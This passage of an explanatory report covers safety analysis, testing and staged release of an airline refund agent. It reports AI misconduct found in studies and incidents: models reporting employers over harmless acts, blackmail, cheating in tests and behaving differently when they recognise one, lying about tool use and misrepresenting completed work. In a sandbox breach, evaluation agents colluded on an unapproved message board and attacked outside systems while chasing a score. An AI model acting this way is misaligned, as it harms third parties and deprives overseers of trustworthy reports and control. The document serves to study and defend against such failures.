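The analysts then draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and the information each controller gets back. The refunds supervisor controls the agent by setting the policy and switching it off, and receives logs and complaints. The agent controls the payment system through the refund tool, and receives booking records and payment confirmations. The diagram alone can expose a fault. For example, if the supervisor can switch the agent off at any moment but sees the logs only once a month, the switch will do little to stop a trick that spreads in a day.

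The method is well suited to an opaque agent because engineers can draw the diagram without understanding how a controller makes its decisions. They have always included people in these diagrams without a model of their brains, and they can include a neural network in the same way.

Next, the analysts ask how each control action could be unsafe. The table lists the answers for "issue refund". Each entry gives the real circumstances that make the action unsafe, not the agent's beliefs about them, because a wrong belief is a cause, and the analysts consider causes in the last step.

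| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The agent doesn't issue a refund when the airline has cancelled the flight and the passenger has asked for her money back | H-2 |
| Given when harmful | The agent issues a refund when the ticket meets none of the four cancellation conditions | H-1 |
| Given too early or too late | The agent issues a refund before the cancellation has gone through, while the passenger can still fly | H-1 |
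| Stopped too soon or repeated | The agent stops after refunding two of the four passengers on a cancelled flight, or issues a second refund when the first has already gone through | H-2 or H-1 |

The last row stretches the original method slightly. Leveson's handbook applies "stopped too soon" and "applied too long" only to actions that last for some time, such as braking. Refunding a group one ticket at a time fits that description, though a single refund does not. Strictly, a repeated refund belongs with those given when harmful, because the airline has already paid. We consider it separately because an agent that gets no reply from a tool often tries again.

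The handbook advises listing a situation even when a safeguard already exists, since the safeguard may fail or be inadequate. The repeated refund therefore belongs on the list, even though the refund tool rejects payments above the fare. As described earlier, the tool could pay twice if two requests ran at the same moment.

According to the handbook, the four types are provably complete, so every unsafe refund decision fits somewhere in the table. But an analyst still has to think of the circumstances in which each type could occur. For example, the row for refunds not given when needed would cover a passenger whose flight has been "delayed" for two days only if the analyst asked when a passenger might need a refund and looked beyond formal cancellations.

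The last step is to work out what could cause each unsafe action. For the repeated refund, there are several candidates:

- The tool makes the payment but times out before confirming it, so the agent believes the payment failed.
- The agent's instructions tell it to retry every failed call, with no exception for payments.
- A supervisor tells the agent to refund everyone on a flight, unaware that a colleague gave the same order an hour earlier.

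The handbook has a similar case in which an aircraft's automatic brakes fail to engage. During a skid the wheels may stop turning for a moment. The sensor detects this accurately, but the brake controller wrongly registers the aircraft as having come to a halt.

Analysts must also consider correct commands that have no effect. The agent may issue the right refund to an expired card while the tool reports success. Each cause needs a different remedy. A unique number on every refund would let the payment system recognise a repeat, but wouldn't help with the expired card. If the network misapplied the policy for reasons nobody can find, analysts can still require a check outside the model.

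### Recent uses on language-model agents

Researchers have begun to apply the method to language-model agents. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies its steps to an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The agent has only three tools, which list events, change them and send emails. In the paper's example, a user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease that clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why. This happens even though each tool works as it should and there is no attacker.

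They first listed everyone affected, including the colleagues, and restated what each person values as a possible loss. From these losses they derived rules that software outside the model could enforce. One rule keeps private details out of emails to people who aren't entitled to see them, and another requires an email to every attendee after each change. They then checked the rules on a formal model of the agent and its tools. The checking program quickly found leaks without the rules, but with them it found none in any sequence of steps up to a fixed length. They had not yet built the software to enforce the rules on a running agent, so the check shows that the rules fit together but not that they work in practice.

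Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) describe a larger application in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They studied a coding agent inside an AI company, using a composite picture drawn from public documents, and identified six losses and eight hazards. One of the unsafe actions they list is a correct shutdown command that arrives after the agent has done harm, possibly because the approval procedure was slow or an alert was stuck in a queue. Testing the model alone would not reveal this problem, because it lies in the company's procedures.

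Carlucci and colleagues paired STPA with a method that looks for harm arising from the ordinary variation in people's work. Their analysis suggested that when a company installs a new model, monitors tuned to the old one may suddenly be unsuited to the new one. It also suggested that a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation alongside its code will tend to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code. Both could happen at the airline. But the researchers had no operational data, so they couldn't confirm that either happens in practice.

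They acknowledge that the results depend on the analysts, since different people working from the same documents would plausibly identify different hazards. A language model proposed many of the causes, which may have skewed the selection, so they call the results candidates rather than a complete list. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) addresses this last concern by applying STPA to the AI tools that help people with safety analysis. It treats the language model, the software that validates its output and the engineer on call as controllers that could each act unsafely.

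Tuan and Sanyal tested how well a language model can write the list by itself. They asked it for sets of 30 scenarios for agents in finance, insurance and healthcare, and checked each set against 25 requirements taken from the relevant laws. The scenarios covered 48.3% of the requirements on average when the model received a structured description of the industry and its rules, and about 41% when it received only the agent's role and the name of the industry. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

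The researchers made the test harder by withholding 30% of the rules from the structured description to avoid giving away the answers. But the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4, wrote the scenarios and judged which requirements they covered, which made the test more lenient. Even so, the scenarios missed about half of a list of requirements that already existed in published law. The researchers' proposed standard for certifying an agent is 95% coverage. An airline could use a language model to add to its list of situations, but shouldn't let it decide when the list is finished.

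### Covering combinations

Many failures happen only when two or more conditions occur together. The airline might describe each conversation by ten factors, such as the type of ticket, the flight's status, the reason for the request and the state of the tools. If each factor has four possible values, there are $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, combinations, too many to write or judge.

There are far fewer pairs of values. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair has $4 \times 4 = 16$ combinations of values, for a total of 720. Each test sets one value for every factor, so it covers 45 of these. Covering all 720 takes at least 16 tests, and a well-chosen set of a few dozen can do it.

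A smaller example shows how this works and what it misses. With three factors of two values each, there are eight combinations, but these four tests cover every pair:

| Test | Insurance | Flight | Refund tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Operating | Working |
| 2 | Yes | Cancelled | Timing out |
| 3 | No | Operating | Timing out |
| 4 | No | Cancelled | Working |

The tests will expose any failure that depends on two of these factors, but they may miss one that depends on all three. For instance, no test combines an uninsured passenger, a cancelled flight and a refund tool that is timing out.

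Whether pairs are enough depends on how many factors usually combine to cause a failure. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Richard Kuhn of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, with Dolores Wallace and Albert Gallo of NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, examined failures in medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. A single factor triggered 29% to 68% of the failures, depending on the software. One or two factors accounted for 70% to 97%, and no failure needed more than six.

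Testing only pairs of values would therefore have missed up to 30% of these failures. The number of tests needed grows quickly as the combinations get larger. With ten factors of four values each, covering every combination of three takes at least 64 tests, and covering every combination of six takes at least 4,096.

Kuhn and colleagues' figures may not apply to agents. Programmers write conventional software as explicit conditions, each usually involving only a few variables. A neural network can combine hundreds of features of a message in one decision, and nothing in its design limits it to a few. The factors are also less definite. "Flight cancelled" is a value in a database, but "customer is upset" covers many different messages, and the agent may handle some well and others badly.

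Agents also don't fail every time they meet the same conditions. If an agent mishandles a pair of conditions in one run out of ten, and only one test contains that pair, running the test once has a 10% chance of exposing the fault. The airline would need to run it 29 times for a 95% chance. Finally, the method covers the values of the factors but not the order of events. The tests will leave out the customer who upgrades and then cancels unless one of the ten factors is recent changes to the booking. Covering pairs still avoids obvious gaps with few tests, but passing those tests justifies less confidence in an agent than it might in conventional software.

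### Estimating what the list misses

A log of real conversations gives the airline a way to estimate how many situations it hasn't seen. The method comes from Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good, who published it in 1953. Suppose staff sort 2,000 logged conversations into types and find 40 that are the only one of their type. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next conversation will be of an unseen type is

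$$\hat{P}_{\text{unseen}} = \frac{n_1}{N} = \frac{40}{2{,}000} = 2\%$$

where $n_1$ is the number of types seen exactly once and $N$ is the number of conversations. To see why, imagine removing one conversation from the log and checking whether the other 1,999 include any of its type. For 40 of the 2,000, they don't. Each of those 40 would have been a surprise to someone who had seen all the others, so surprises make up about 2% of conversations.

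The airline should then expect about 200 of the next 10,000 conversations, or 2%, to be of types missing from the log. If another 15 types appeared in the log exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 1.2% to 2.8% for that share.

The answer also depends on how finely the staff sort the conversations. If they put all delays into one type, a two-day delay won't look new, but if they make a separate type for each unusual wording, nearly every conversation will. They should put two conversations in the same type only if the agent ought to handle them the same way.

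The rule assumes that conversations arrive independently and that conditions stay the same, and a storm breaks both assumptions. A single storm during the logging period may have produced 300 similar conversations, which would make storm delays look like a common type. Counting each storm once would partly fix this. If the log covers only June and July, the estimate applies only to similar days, not to January. It also stops applying once the airline buys another carrier or introduces a new fare.

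Good-Turing estimates how much is missing from the log, not from the airline's list of scenarios, which may come mostly from analysis. To check the list, staff can take a fresh sample of conversations and count those that fit no scenario. If 130 out of 2,000 don't fit, the list misses about 6.5% of current traffic. Neither figure shows how much harm the missing situations could do. Most may be minor, such as questions about musical instruments in the cabin, but one may be serious, such as the two-day delay.

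### Comparing options without agreed probabilities

A list of scenarios doesn't show how likely each one is, and people may disagree about that with no way to settle it. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank their hazards because they lacked the data to estimate frequency or severity, and they thought numbers would give a false impression of precision. Even without agreed likelihoods, the airline still has to choose how to release its agent.

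Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation proposed a way to make such choices in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). In robust decision making, analysts don't first agree on the most likely future and then find the best plan for it. They use a computer to simulate each plan in a large number of futures, often thousands, and look for a plan that does reasonably well in most of them. One common measure is regret, the difference between what an option costs in a given future and what the best option would have cost there:

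$$\text{Regret}(a, f) = \text{Cost}(a, f) - \min_{a'} \text{Cost}(a', f)$$

Here $a$ is the option, $f$ is the future and $a'$ ranges over all the options. The table compares three ways of releasing the agent, using invented yearly costs in thousands of dollars, with the regret in brackets.

| Option | Quiet year | Major storm | A refund trick spreads online | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
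| Agent issues all refunds alone | 100 (0) | 800 (350) | 900 (450) | 450 |
| Agent issues refunds alone, but staff approve them on disrupted days | 200 (100) | 450 (0) | 600 (150) | **150** |
| Staff approve every refund | 400 (300) | 700 (250) | 450 (0) | 300 |

Each option is best in one of the three futures. The mixed option has the lowest maximum regret, because it never costs over \$150,000 more than the best choice.

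The airline can also work out which beliefs would justify a different choice. Suppose the storm and the trick are equally likely and only one of the three futures can happen. Full independence then has the lowest average cost only if the chance of a quiet year is above about 76%. Managers who disagree about whether that chance is 40% or 60% don't need to resolve the disagreement, because the mixed option costs less on average either way.

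A serious weakness of maximum regret is that it depends on which futures are in the table. Suppose we add one in which the supplier updates the model and it begins to misread an insurance clause on ordinary days. The three options might cost \$2 million, \$1.9 million and \$600,000 in that future. The mixed option's maximum regret rises to \$1.3 million, and having staff approve every refund becomes the best choice, with a maximum of \$300,000. An extreme future can also determine the result even if it is very unlikely.

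Lempert and colleagues reduce this problem by using the comparison to improve the plans as well as to choose one. They look for what the bad futures have in common. If the mixed option does badly mainly when the model has just changed, the airline could add a rule that staff approve all refunds for two weeks after an update, and then run the comparison again. This makes a plan less sensitive to the futures included in the comparison, but it can't protect against kinds of futures that nobody included.

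### Designing for an incomplete list

Fox argued in 1993 that designers can't predict every circumstance in which a system will run. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) raises the same objection about language-model agents, arguing that their possible failures are open-ended and nobody can list them at design time. It concludes that agents need several layers of protection while they run.

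The premise seems right, because an airline can list everything its agent can do, even though it will never list everything a customer might say. The agent has six tools that change the database, and there are four types of unsafe action for each, so the analysts have 24 boxes to fill, plus a few more for the refund tool. They can fill them all even though the circumstances within each box remain open-ended. The list of actions is not so short for an agent that can browse the whole web or run any command on a computer, which is a good reason to give an agent only the tools it needs. Doshi and colleagues restrict their method to agents with one specific task because it is hard to state precise safety requirements for anything broader.

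If the airline accepts that its list is incomplete, it should use the operating domain to state where the agent may act, and send everything else to staff by default. If it listed forbidden situations instead, the agent would be free to act in any situation that nobody had thought of. The airline should also set limits on damage that work whether or not anyone recognises the situation. A cap on daily refunds, for example, applies during a storm, a fraud or an event that nobody has imagined, although, as in the earlier example, it can also block payments that the airline owes.

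The airline can also make mistakes easier to undo. If it holds a cancelled seat for an hour before reselling it, the passenger whose Chicago ticket the agent cancelled by mistake has a chance to get the seat back. The hold helps whatever caused the mistake, but the airline loses some sales on nearly full flights.

Sending unfamiliar cases to staff works only if something identifies them as unfamiliar. A check on the share of cancelled flights would detect most storms. It would miss a flight that stays "delayed" for two days, because the airline hasn't cancelled it and each message about it looks like an ordinary complaint. A second check, on how long passengers have waited, would detect that case, but only an airline that had already thought of long delays would install it. For situations that no check detects, the airline has to rely on its limits on damage and on staff who read enough conversations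 to notice something new.

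## Testing agents in simulated situations

A list of situations is useful only once the airline finds out what its agent does in them. It can find out by simulating them, so that the agent can act without affecting anyone. The airline can't wait for a real blizzard to close Denver's airport, and it shouldn't experiment on stranded passengers.

### The parts of a simulated test

A test might simulate a passenger who wants a refund for her \$420 ticket because the airline cancelled her flight out of Denver for snow. The starting state is everything that is true before she writes to the agent: an unused ticket, a cancelled flight and no earlier refund. Testers restore this state before every run so that a refund in one run doesn't affect the next.

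A language model usually plays the passenger, following instructions that the agent can't see. The instructions might be to ask for cash rather than a voucher, give the booking reference only when asked, and lose patience after three messages. Unlike a fixed script, a simulated passenger can respond to whatever the agent writes, but it can also make mistakes. If it departs from its instructions and accepts a voucher, the test may record a failure that wasn't the agent's fault.

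The agent also needs tools, so the airline can connect its own refund tool to a copy of the database and a dummy payment system, then inject a fault. Suppose the dummy system pays the \$420 but times out before confirming it. The agent tries again, and the refund tool rejects the request because the total would exceed the fare. The agent then tells the passenger that she isn't entitled to a refund. A check of the final state would pass this run because the records show one payment of \$420. But the passenger believes the airline has kept her money.

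A different fault, a failed payment, exposes a mistake in the refund tool described earlier. The tool records each refund before paying it, so if the payment fails, the record shows a refund that never happened, and the tool rejects every further attempt. The proof that the airline never refunds more than the fare still holds, but the passenger doesn't get the refund.

| Injected fault | What the agent does | Money paid | What the passenger hears | What reveals the failure |
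|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment succeeds, confirmation times out | Looks up the payment | \$420 | She has her refund | No failure |
| Payment succeeds, confirmation times out | Tries again and gets a rejection | \$420 | No refund is due | The agent's message |
| Payment fails | Reads the refund record | \$0 | She has her refund | The payment system |

The judge therefore has to compare the agent's message with what the payment system did. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) similarly argue that testers should verify success with evidence other than the model's own account. Ordinary code can check the payment, but a person or another language model has to decide whether the message was true.

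### Letting a language model play the other parts

Building a working copy of every tool takes time. In 2023 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues tried a shortcut called ToolEmu. The tester described what each tool did, and GPT-4 wrote a plausible reply whenever the agent called it. Human reviewers judged that about 69% of the failures found this way could really happen. The method is quick, but an imitated payment system may report a refund and have no record of it two messages later. An airline with about a dozen tools would do better to use the tools' real code.

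Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an open-source program that automates more of the work. A person writes a short "seed instruction" describing a situation and what to look for. A language model called the auditor then invents the details, simulates the users and tools, and adapts to what the tested model does. If an approach fails, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another. A judge model scores the conversation from 1 to 10 on 36 qualities, such as deception of the user.

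Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Five models took turns as auditor and judge, which produced 555 conversations and 2,775 scores for each tested model. Some of the tests gave a model a job inside a fictional company and hid evidence of wrongdoing among its files. A few models tried to report their employer even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water into the ocean. Tests that included only real wrongdoing would have missed this behavior. Anthropic suggests that the models were partly responding to the pattern of a corporate scandal story.

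According to Anthropic, Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. But it still depends on people for ideas, because Anthropic found that models were poor at inventing realistic situations from nothing, though good at producing variations on an existing one. As an auditor, Gemini 2.5 Pro confused itself with the model under test in about 10% of conversations and made at least one malformed tool call in about 30%.

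Petri tests for many kinds of bad behaviour in situations that a person has chosen. Bloom, which Anthropic released later in 2025, tests for one behaviour and generates the situations itself. It analyses what the behaviour involves, creates scenarios meant to provoke it, runs them and scores the results. The airline could use it to generate 100 conversations that might lead the agent to grant forbidden refunds out of sympathy.

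Bloom's first published results cover 16 models and four behaviours, including flattering a user's delusions and carrying out sabotage when instructed. Bloom ran 100 scenarios per behaviour and repeated each set three times. The main measure is the "elicitation rate", the share of conversations that the judge scores at 7 or more out of 10.

### Testing the judge and the test

Anthropic tested 11 models as possible judges for Bloom by comparing their scores with people's scores on 40 conversations. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed most closely with people, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean it ranked the conversations in the same order as they did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75, GPT-5 0.47 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B 0.23, so the choice of judge matters a lot.

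The airline needs to know the share of failures the judge misses, and even the best of these figures doesn't measure that. A judge could rank conversations well and still score most forbidden refunds at 6, just below the threshold. There were also only 40 conversations for 12 behaviours, or about three each. To measure the share missed, the airline could ask experienced staff to label a few hundred conversations, including at least 50 with known failures, and then count how many of the failures the judge flags.

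Judges can also be inconsistent or biased. When Anthropic had the same model score the same Petri conversations twice, the two sets of scores usually correlated at between 0.75 and 0.85. GPT-5 scored three OpenAI models more leniently than other judges did. An airline whose agent and judge come from the same supplier should check for this bias.

Another check is to plant a fault in a model and see whether the test detects it, as in the auditing experiments described earlier. Anthropic instructed Claude models to show ten odd habits, and Bloom distinguished nine of the altered models from the ordinary ones. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did about as often.

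Tuan and Sanyal ran a harder version of this check in their study of tests derived from industry rules. They generated 1,800 scenarios by four methods and planted 25 faults in agents' instructions, such as a wrong legal threshold. Scenarios derived from a structured description of the rules covered about half of the legal requirements, compared with 33.1% for scenarios that combined invented customer types with categories of request. But better coverage didn't lead to better detection. The rule-based sets contained a scenario that should have exposed the fault in 55% of cases and actually exposed it in 40%. For the sets with invented customers, the figures were 57% and 53%.

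With only 25 faults, these differences may be due to chance, and they varied with the model that wrote the scenarios. Tuan also founded the company that develops the platform. Still, a test can cover a rule and miss a fault in it. Suppose someone mistakenly tells the airline's agent that customers may cancel within 48 hours of booking instead of 24. A test with a three-day-old booking covers the rule, but the agent passes because only a booking between 24 and 48 hours old would reveal the error.

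### Replaying real conversations

Invented scenarios can't show how often a model will fail with customers, because nobody knows how closely the scenarios match what customers ask. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) used real conversations instead. The researchers took a random sample of conversations with an existing ChatGPT model, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message. A new model then wrote the next reply. An automated grader counted the bad replies, and the researchers used the rate to forecast how often the new model would reply badly once in use.

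The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the group forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It revised the forecasts after the model's release but before anyone on the team had looked at the real results. The table shows five of the 20, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
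|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was off by only 4%, even though the rate had more than tripled. The least accurate forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. This was 21 times as common as forecast.

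The method did well when behaviour changed substantially. Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that nothing would change was about as accurate. The forecasts beat that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse.

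Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the test software and the real service. They calculate that without those differences, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users asked for mattered less, but the study covered successive versions of the same product. An airline's old conversations would be of little use for testing how an agent handles a new kind of fare or the first major storm.

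The method is harder to apply to agents because their tools depend on a changing world. If the airline replays a refund request from March, the booking may no longer exist. Running the new agent on the live database could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues studied this problem using about 120,000 records of a coding agent at work inside OpenAI. A language model imitated the tools, with access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool replies and read-only versions of network services. Another model then tried to tell real records from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated record for the real one 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had none of this extra material, and 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, when it had all of it.

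Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method. The group also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on them were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. So an independent auditor could learn something about a chatbot without the developer's records, but nobody has shown that this works for agents.

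Like any random test, a replay of conversations can easily miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A replay of one million would have only about a 10% chance of including it.

### Searching for failures and correcting for the search

A tester who wants rare failures can go looking for them. Adaptive stress testing, which Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, uses a program to control the system's surroundings. At each step the program chooses a disturbance, such as an unexpected turn by the other aircraft. It learns from earlier runs which choices bring the system closer to failure, and it prefers likely disturbances to unlikely ones. If $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, the program looks for a sequence that ends in failure and makes this sum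 as large as possible:

$$\sum_t \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

The sum is the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence. Suppose the airline's agent fails when three independent conditions, each with a probability of 1 in 10, occur together, and also when two independent conditions, each with a probability of 1 in 100, occur together. The first combination has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a sum of −6.9, while the second has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and a sum of −9.2. The program would report the first, more likely combination, and the airline should probably fix that failure first.

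Searching for failures this way doesn't measure how often they happen. If 300 of the 1,000 conversations in a search end in failure, that mostly reflects how good the program is at finding failures. The same is true of an elicitation rate from Bloom, because the program writes its scenarios to provoke the behaviour. Anthropic warns that Petri's scores are rarely useful in absolute terms, though they help to compare models. When Anthropic used Petri to explore simulated workplaces more broadly, it reported the failures as individual cases, each of which proves that such a failure is possible.

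To recover a rate, testers can use importance sampling, which deliberately over-represents dangerous cases and then gives each one less weight. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of conversation $x$ in real use and $q(x)$ its probability in the test. If $F(x_i)$ is 1 when the agent fails in conversation $x_i$ and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate from $n$ conversations is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,F(x_i)$$

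Suppose a refund tool times out during a storm in 1 of every 10,000 real conversations. The airline runs 2,000 test conversations and includes a storm and a timeout in half of them. The agent fails in 500 of those 1,000 conversations and in none of the others, so the raw failure rate is 25%. Each failure is weighted by the combination's real frequency divided by its test frequency, $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$. The estimated real failure rate is therefore $500 \times 0.0002/2{,}000$, or 1 in 20,000. If the airline had drawn 2,000 real conversations at random, it would have had about a 90% chance of seeing no failures.

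This estimate is precise only for the failure the airline was looking for. An ordinary conversation has a weight of about 2, so one failure among the other 1,000 would have added 1 in 1,000 to the estimate, making it about 21 times as large. Finding no failures in those 1,000 conversations rules out only failure rates above about 0.3%.

The weights also have to be right. The airline might have arrived at 1 in 10,000 by multiplying a 1% chance of a storm by a 1% chance of a time-out. But storms send thousands of people to the website at once. If the tool times out in 10% of storm conversations, the true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, ten times the estimated rate. And when a language model invents the scenarios, nobody knows how likely any of them is in the test or in real use, so the weights can't be calculated. Williams and colleagues start from real conversations, so they suggest adding this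 kind of correction to their method, but they haven't tried it yet.

### When the model can tell that it is a test

Weighting cannot correct for an agent that behaves differently because it recognises the test. The ability to recognise a test is called evaluation awareness, which OpenAI says has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. For example, in the experiment described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to attempt blackmail after researchers suppressed its internal signs that the scenario was fake.

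As one measure of evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues gave a separate copy of the model finished conversations and asked whether each came from a test. The copy classified 98.9% to 100% of conversations from traditional tests as tests, depending on the test, and 5.4% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. This shows that the model can recognise a test when asked, but not that it was considering this while taking one.

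The model's written reasoning gives more direct evidence. In tests for scheming, GPT-5.2 wrote that someone was testing its alignment in 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. It reasoned about how its overseers might check or score it in 62% of cases. These figures may be too low, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Evaluation awareness can also grow during training. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, compares early and late versions of one model from the same training run and reports that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. In Anthropic's first Petri results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score for avoiding misbehaviour, but it was hard to compare with other models because it tended to speculate about being tested.

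The most obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. Petri's simulated users asked 5.8 times as many questions per message as real people and used the word "curious" 233 times as often. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a program that prompts the auditor to rewrite implausible messages, and its developers revised the seed instructions by hand. Together, these changes led to a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models mentioned being tested.

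The developers had made temptations less obvious by placing them later in the conversation and surrounding them with routine material. As a side effect, some models never noticed them. If the airline hides a chance to grant a forbidden refund in the twentieth message of a dull conversation, the agent may pass the test only because it overlooked that chance.

Testers can remove accidental flaws, such as an email with the wrong year, but some unrealistic features are necessary to the test. To find out whether an agent will misuse unusual authority, for example, testers have to give it that authority and an opportunity to misuse it.

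Realism is also hard to measure. One method is to show a judge a real and a simulated conversation and count how often it picks the simulated one as more realistic. When Anthropic gave the auditor the instructions, tools and code from real deployments, this share rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. But Menon found that judges tend to favour whichever conversation they see second, and that simulations look more realistic in these comparisons than when the same judges rate conversations separately. OpenAI's coding comparison shuffled the order, which should cancel the preference for second place, but its figure of 49.5% could still partly reflect a judge that wasn't good at spotting simulations.

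More realistic tests haven't always revealed worse behaviour. In Anthropic's coding tests, added realism didn't significantly change how often models cheated. Most models in the Petri 2.0 comparison also misbehaved about as often as before. This might mean that awareness of being tested had little effect on those behaviours, or that the tests were still easy to recognise. The blackmail experiment shows that awareness can affect behaviour, but nobody yet knows how much it does in an ordinary task such as handling refunds.

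Agents are least likely to recognise replayed conversations as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations. The airline could also have employees pose as customers on the live service, using bookings made for the purpose, and compare the agent's decisions with those in simulation. A clear difference would show that the simulation is misleading, either because the agent recognised it or because the airline built it badly.

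### When a test affects the real world

All these methods assume that an agent can't affect anything outside its test. That assumption failed at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI runs some of its training and evaluation in sandboxes, computing environments meant to be closed off from other systems. During an evaluation of hacking skills, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they also gained access to other outside systems, including one belonging to a customer of Modal Labs.

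The agents weren't supposed to be able to communicate with each other either. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unapproved message board and about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored, which suggests they were still pursuing a good test result when they did real damage.

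Axios reports that a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI on 27 June to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. According to CyberScoop, the behaviour behind the breach first appeared more than two months before the incident, and OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had.

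OpenAI (2026) brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its account of what happened, and asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to assess the agents' behaviour. It also announced changes to its security and to how it aligns its models. OpenAI argues in its later account that safeguards must work as fast as the agents, and that developers may need to slow capability growth until the safeguards catch up.

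A refund agent is far less likely to attack another company, but a simple mistake in testing it could still cause harm. If someone connects the test to the real payment system, 30,000 simulated refunds of \$420 would cost the airline \$12.6 million. The test should use dummy accounts and have no access to live passwords or customers' email addresses. Before the agent runs, an engineer should try to make a small payment from inside the test and confirm that it fails. If the agent reaches a live system, the software should stop the test at once, without waiting for someone on call to decide whether it matters.

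## Deciding whether and how to release an agent

A good simulation can expose many of an agent's faults, but the airline will still only partly understand its agent when it decides whether to release it. The airline can release the agent in stages, letting it do some tasks with little power at first, then giving it more power as evidence comes in.

### Matching autonomy to evidence

An agent's autonomy is how much it can do before a person has to agree. For refunds, the airline could use four levels.

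| Level | What happens when a customer asks for a refund | Evidence the airline needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | The agent suggests an answer, and a clerk does the work | Simulated tests without serious failures |
| Action after approval | The agent prepares the refund, and a clerk approves or rejects it | Signs that clerks notice bad proposals |
| Action within limits | The agent pays small refunds alone and sends the rest to clerks | A clean record under supervision, and limits that code enforces |
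| Unattended action | The agent pays every refund, and staff read the records later | A long record that includes rare situations, and a quick way to detect failures |

An agent can have different levels of autonomy for different tools. For example, it might look up departure times unattended from the first day but need approval for cancellations during the first year.

Evidence gathered at one level of autonomy only partly carries over to the next. For example, a customer who invents a funeral to get a refund gains nothing while clerks approve every refund, but the same story may work, and spread to other customers, once the agent can issue refunds on its own.

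### The case against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) rank agents on five levels by how much the model controls what a program does, and argue that no agent should reach the highest. At the first level, the program only displays the model's output. At the second, the model chooses between branches of the program. At the third, it selects tools and their inputs. At the fourth, it decides which step to take next and when to stop. At the fifth, the only level they call fully autonomous, it writes new code and runs it.

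Mitchell and colleagues recommend agents that leave people some control, because they find many foreseeable harms and no clear benefit in letting agents write their own code. They note that language models are sometimes wrong and often inconsistent, and that one error can spread further when a model controls more steps. At the first four levels of autonomy, developers still write the functions the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting third parties. An agent that writes its own code could open a security hole that no developer foresaw or create a process that gets around a safeguard.

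They support this with a false alarm from 1980, when American computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on the way. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. But the example is better evidence for independent checks than for human approval as such, because those people had a second source of information, which a clerk who sees only the agent's summary of a refund lacks.

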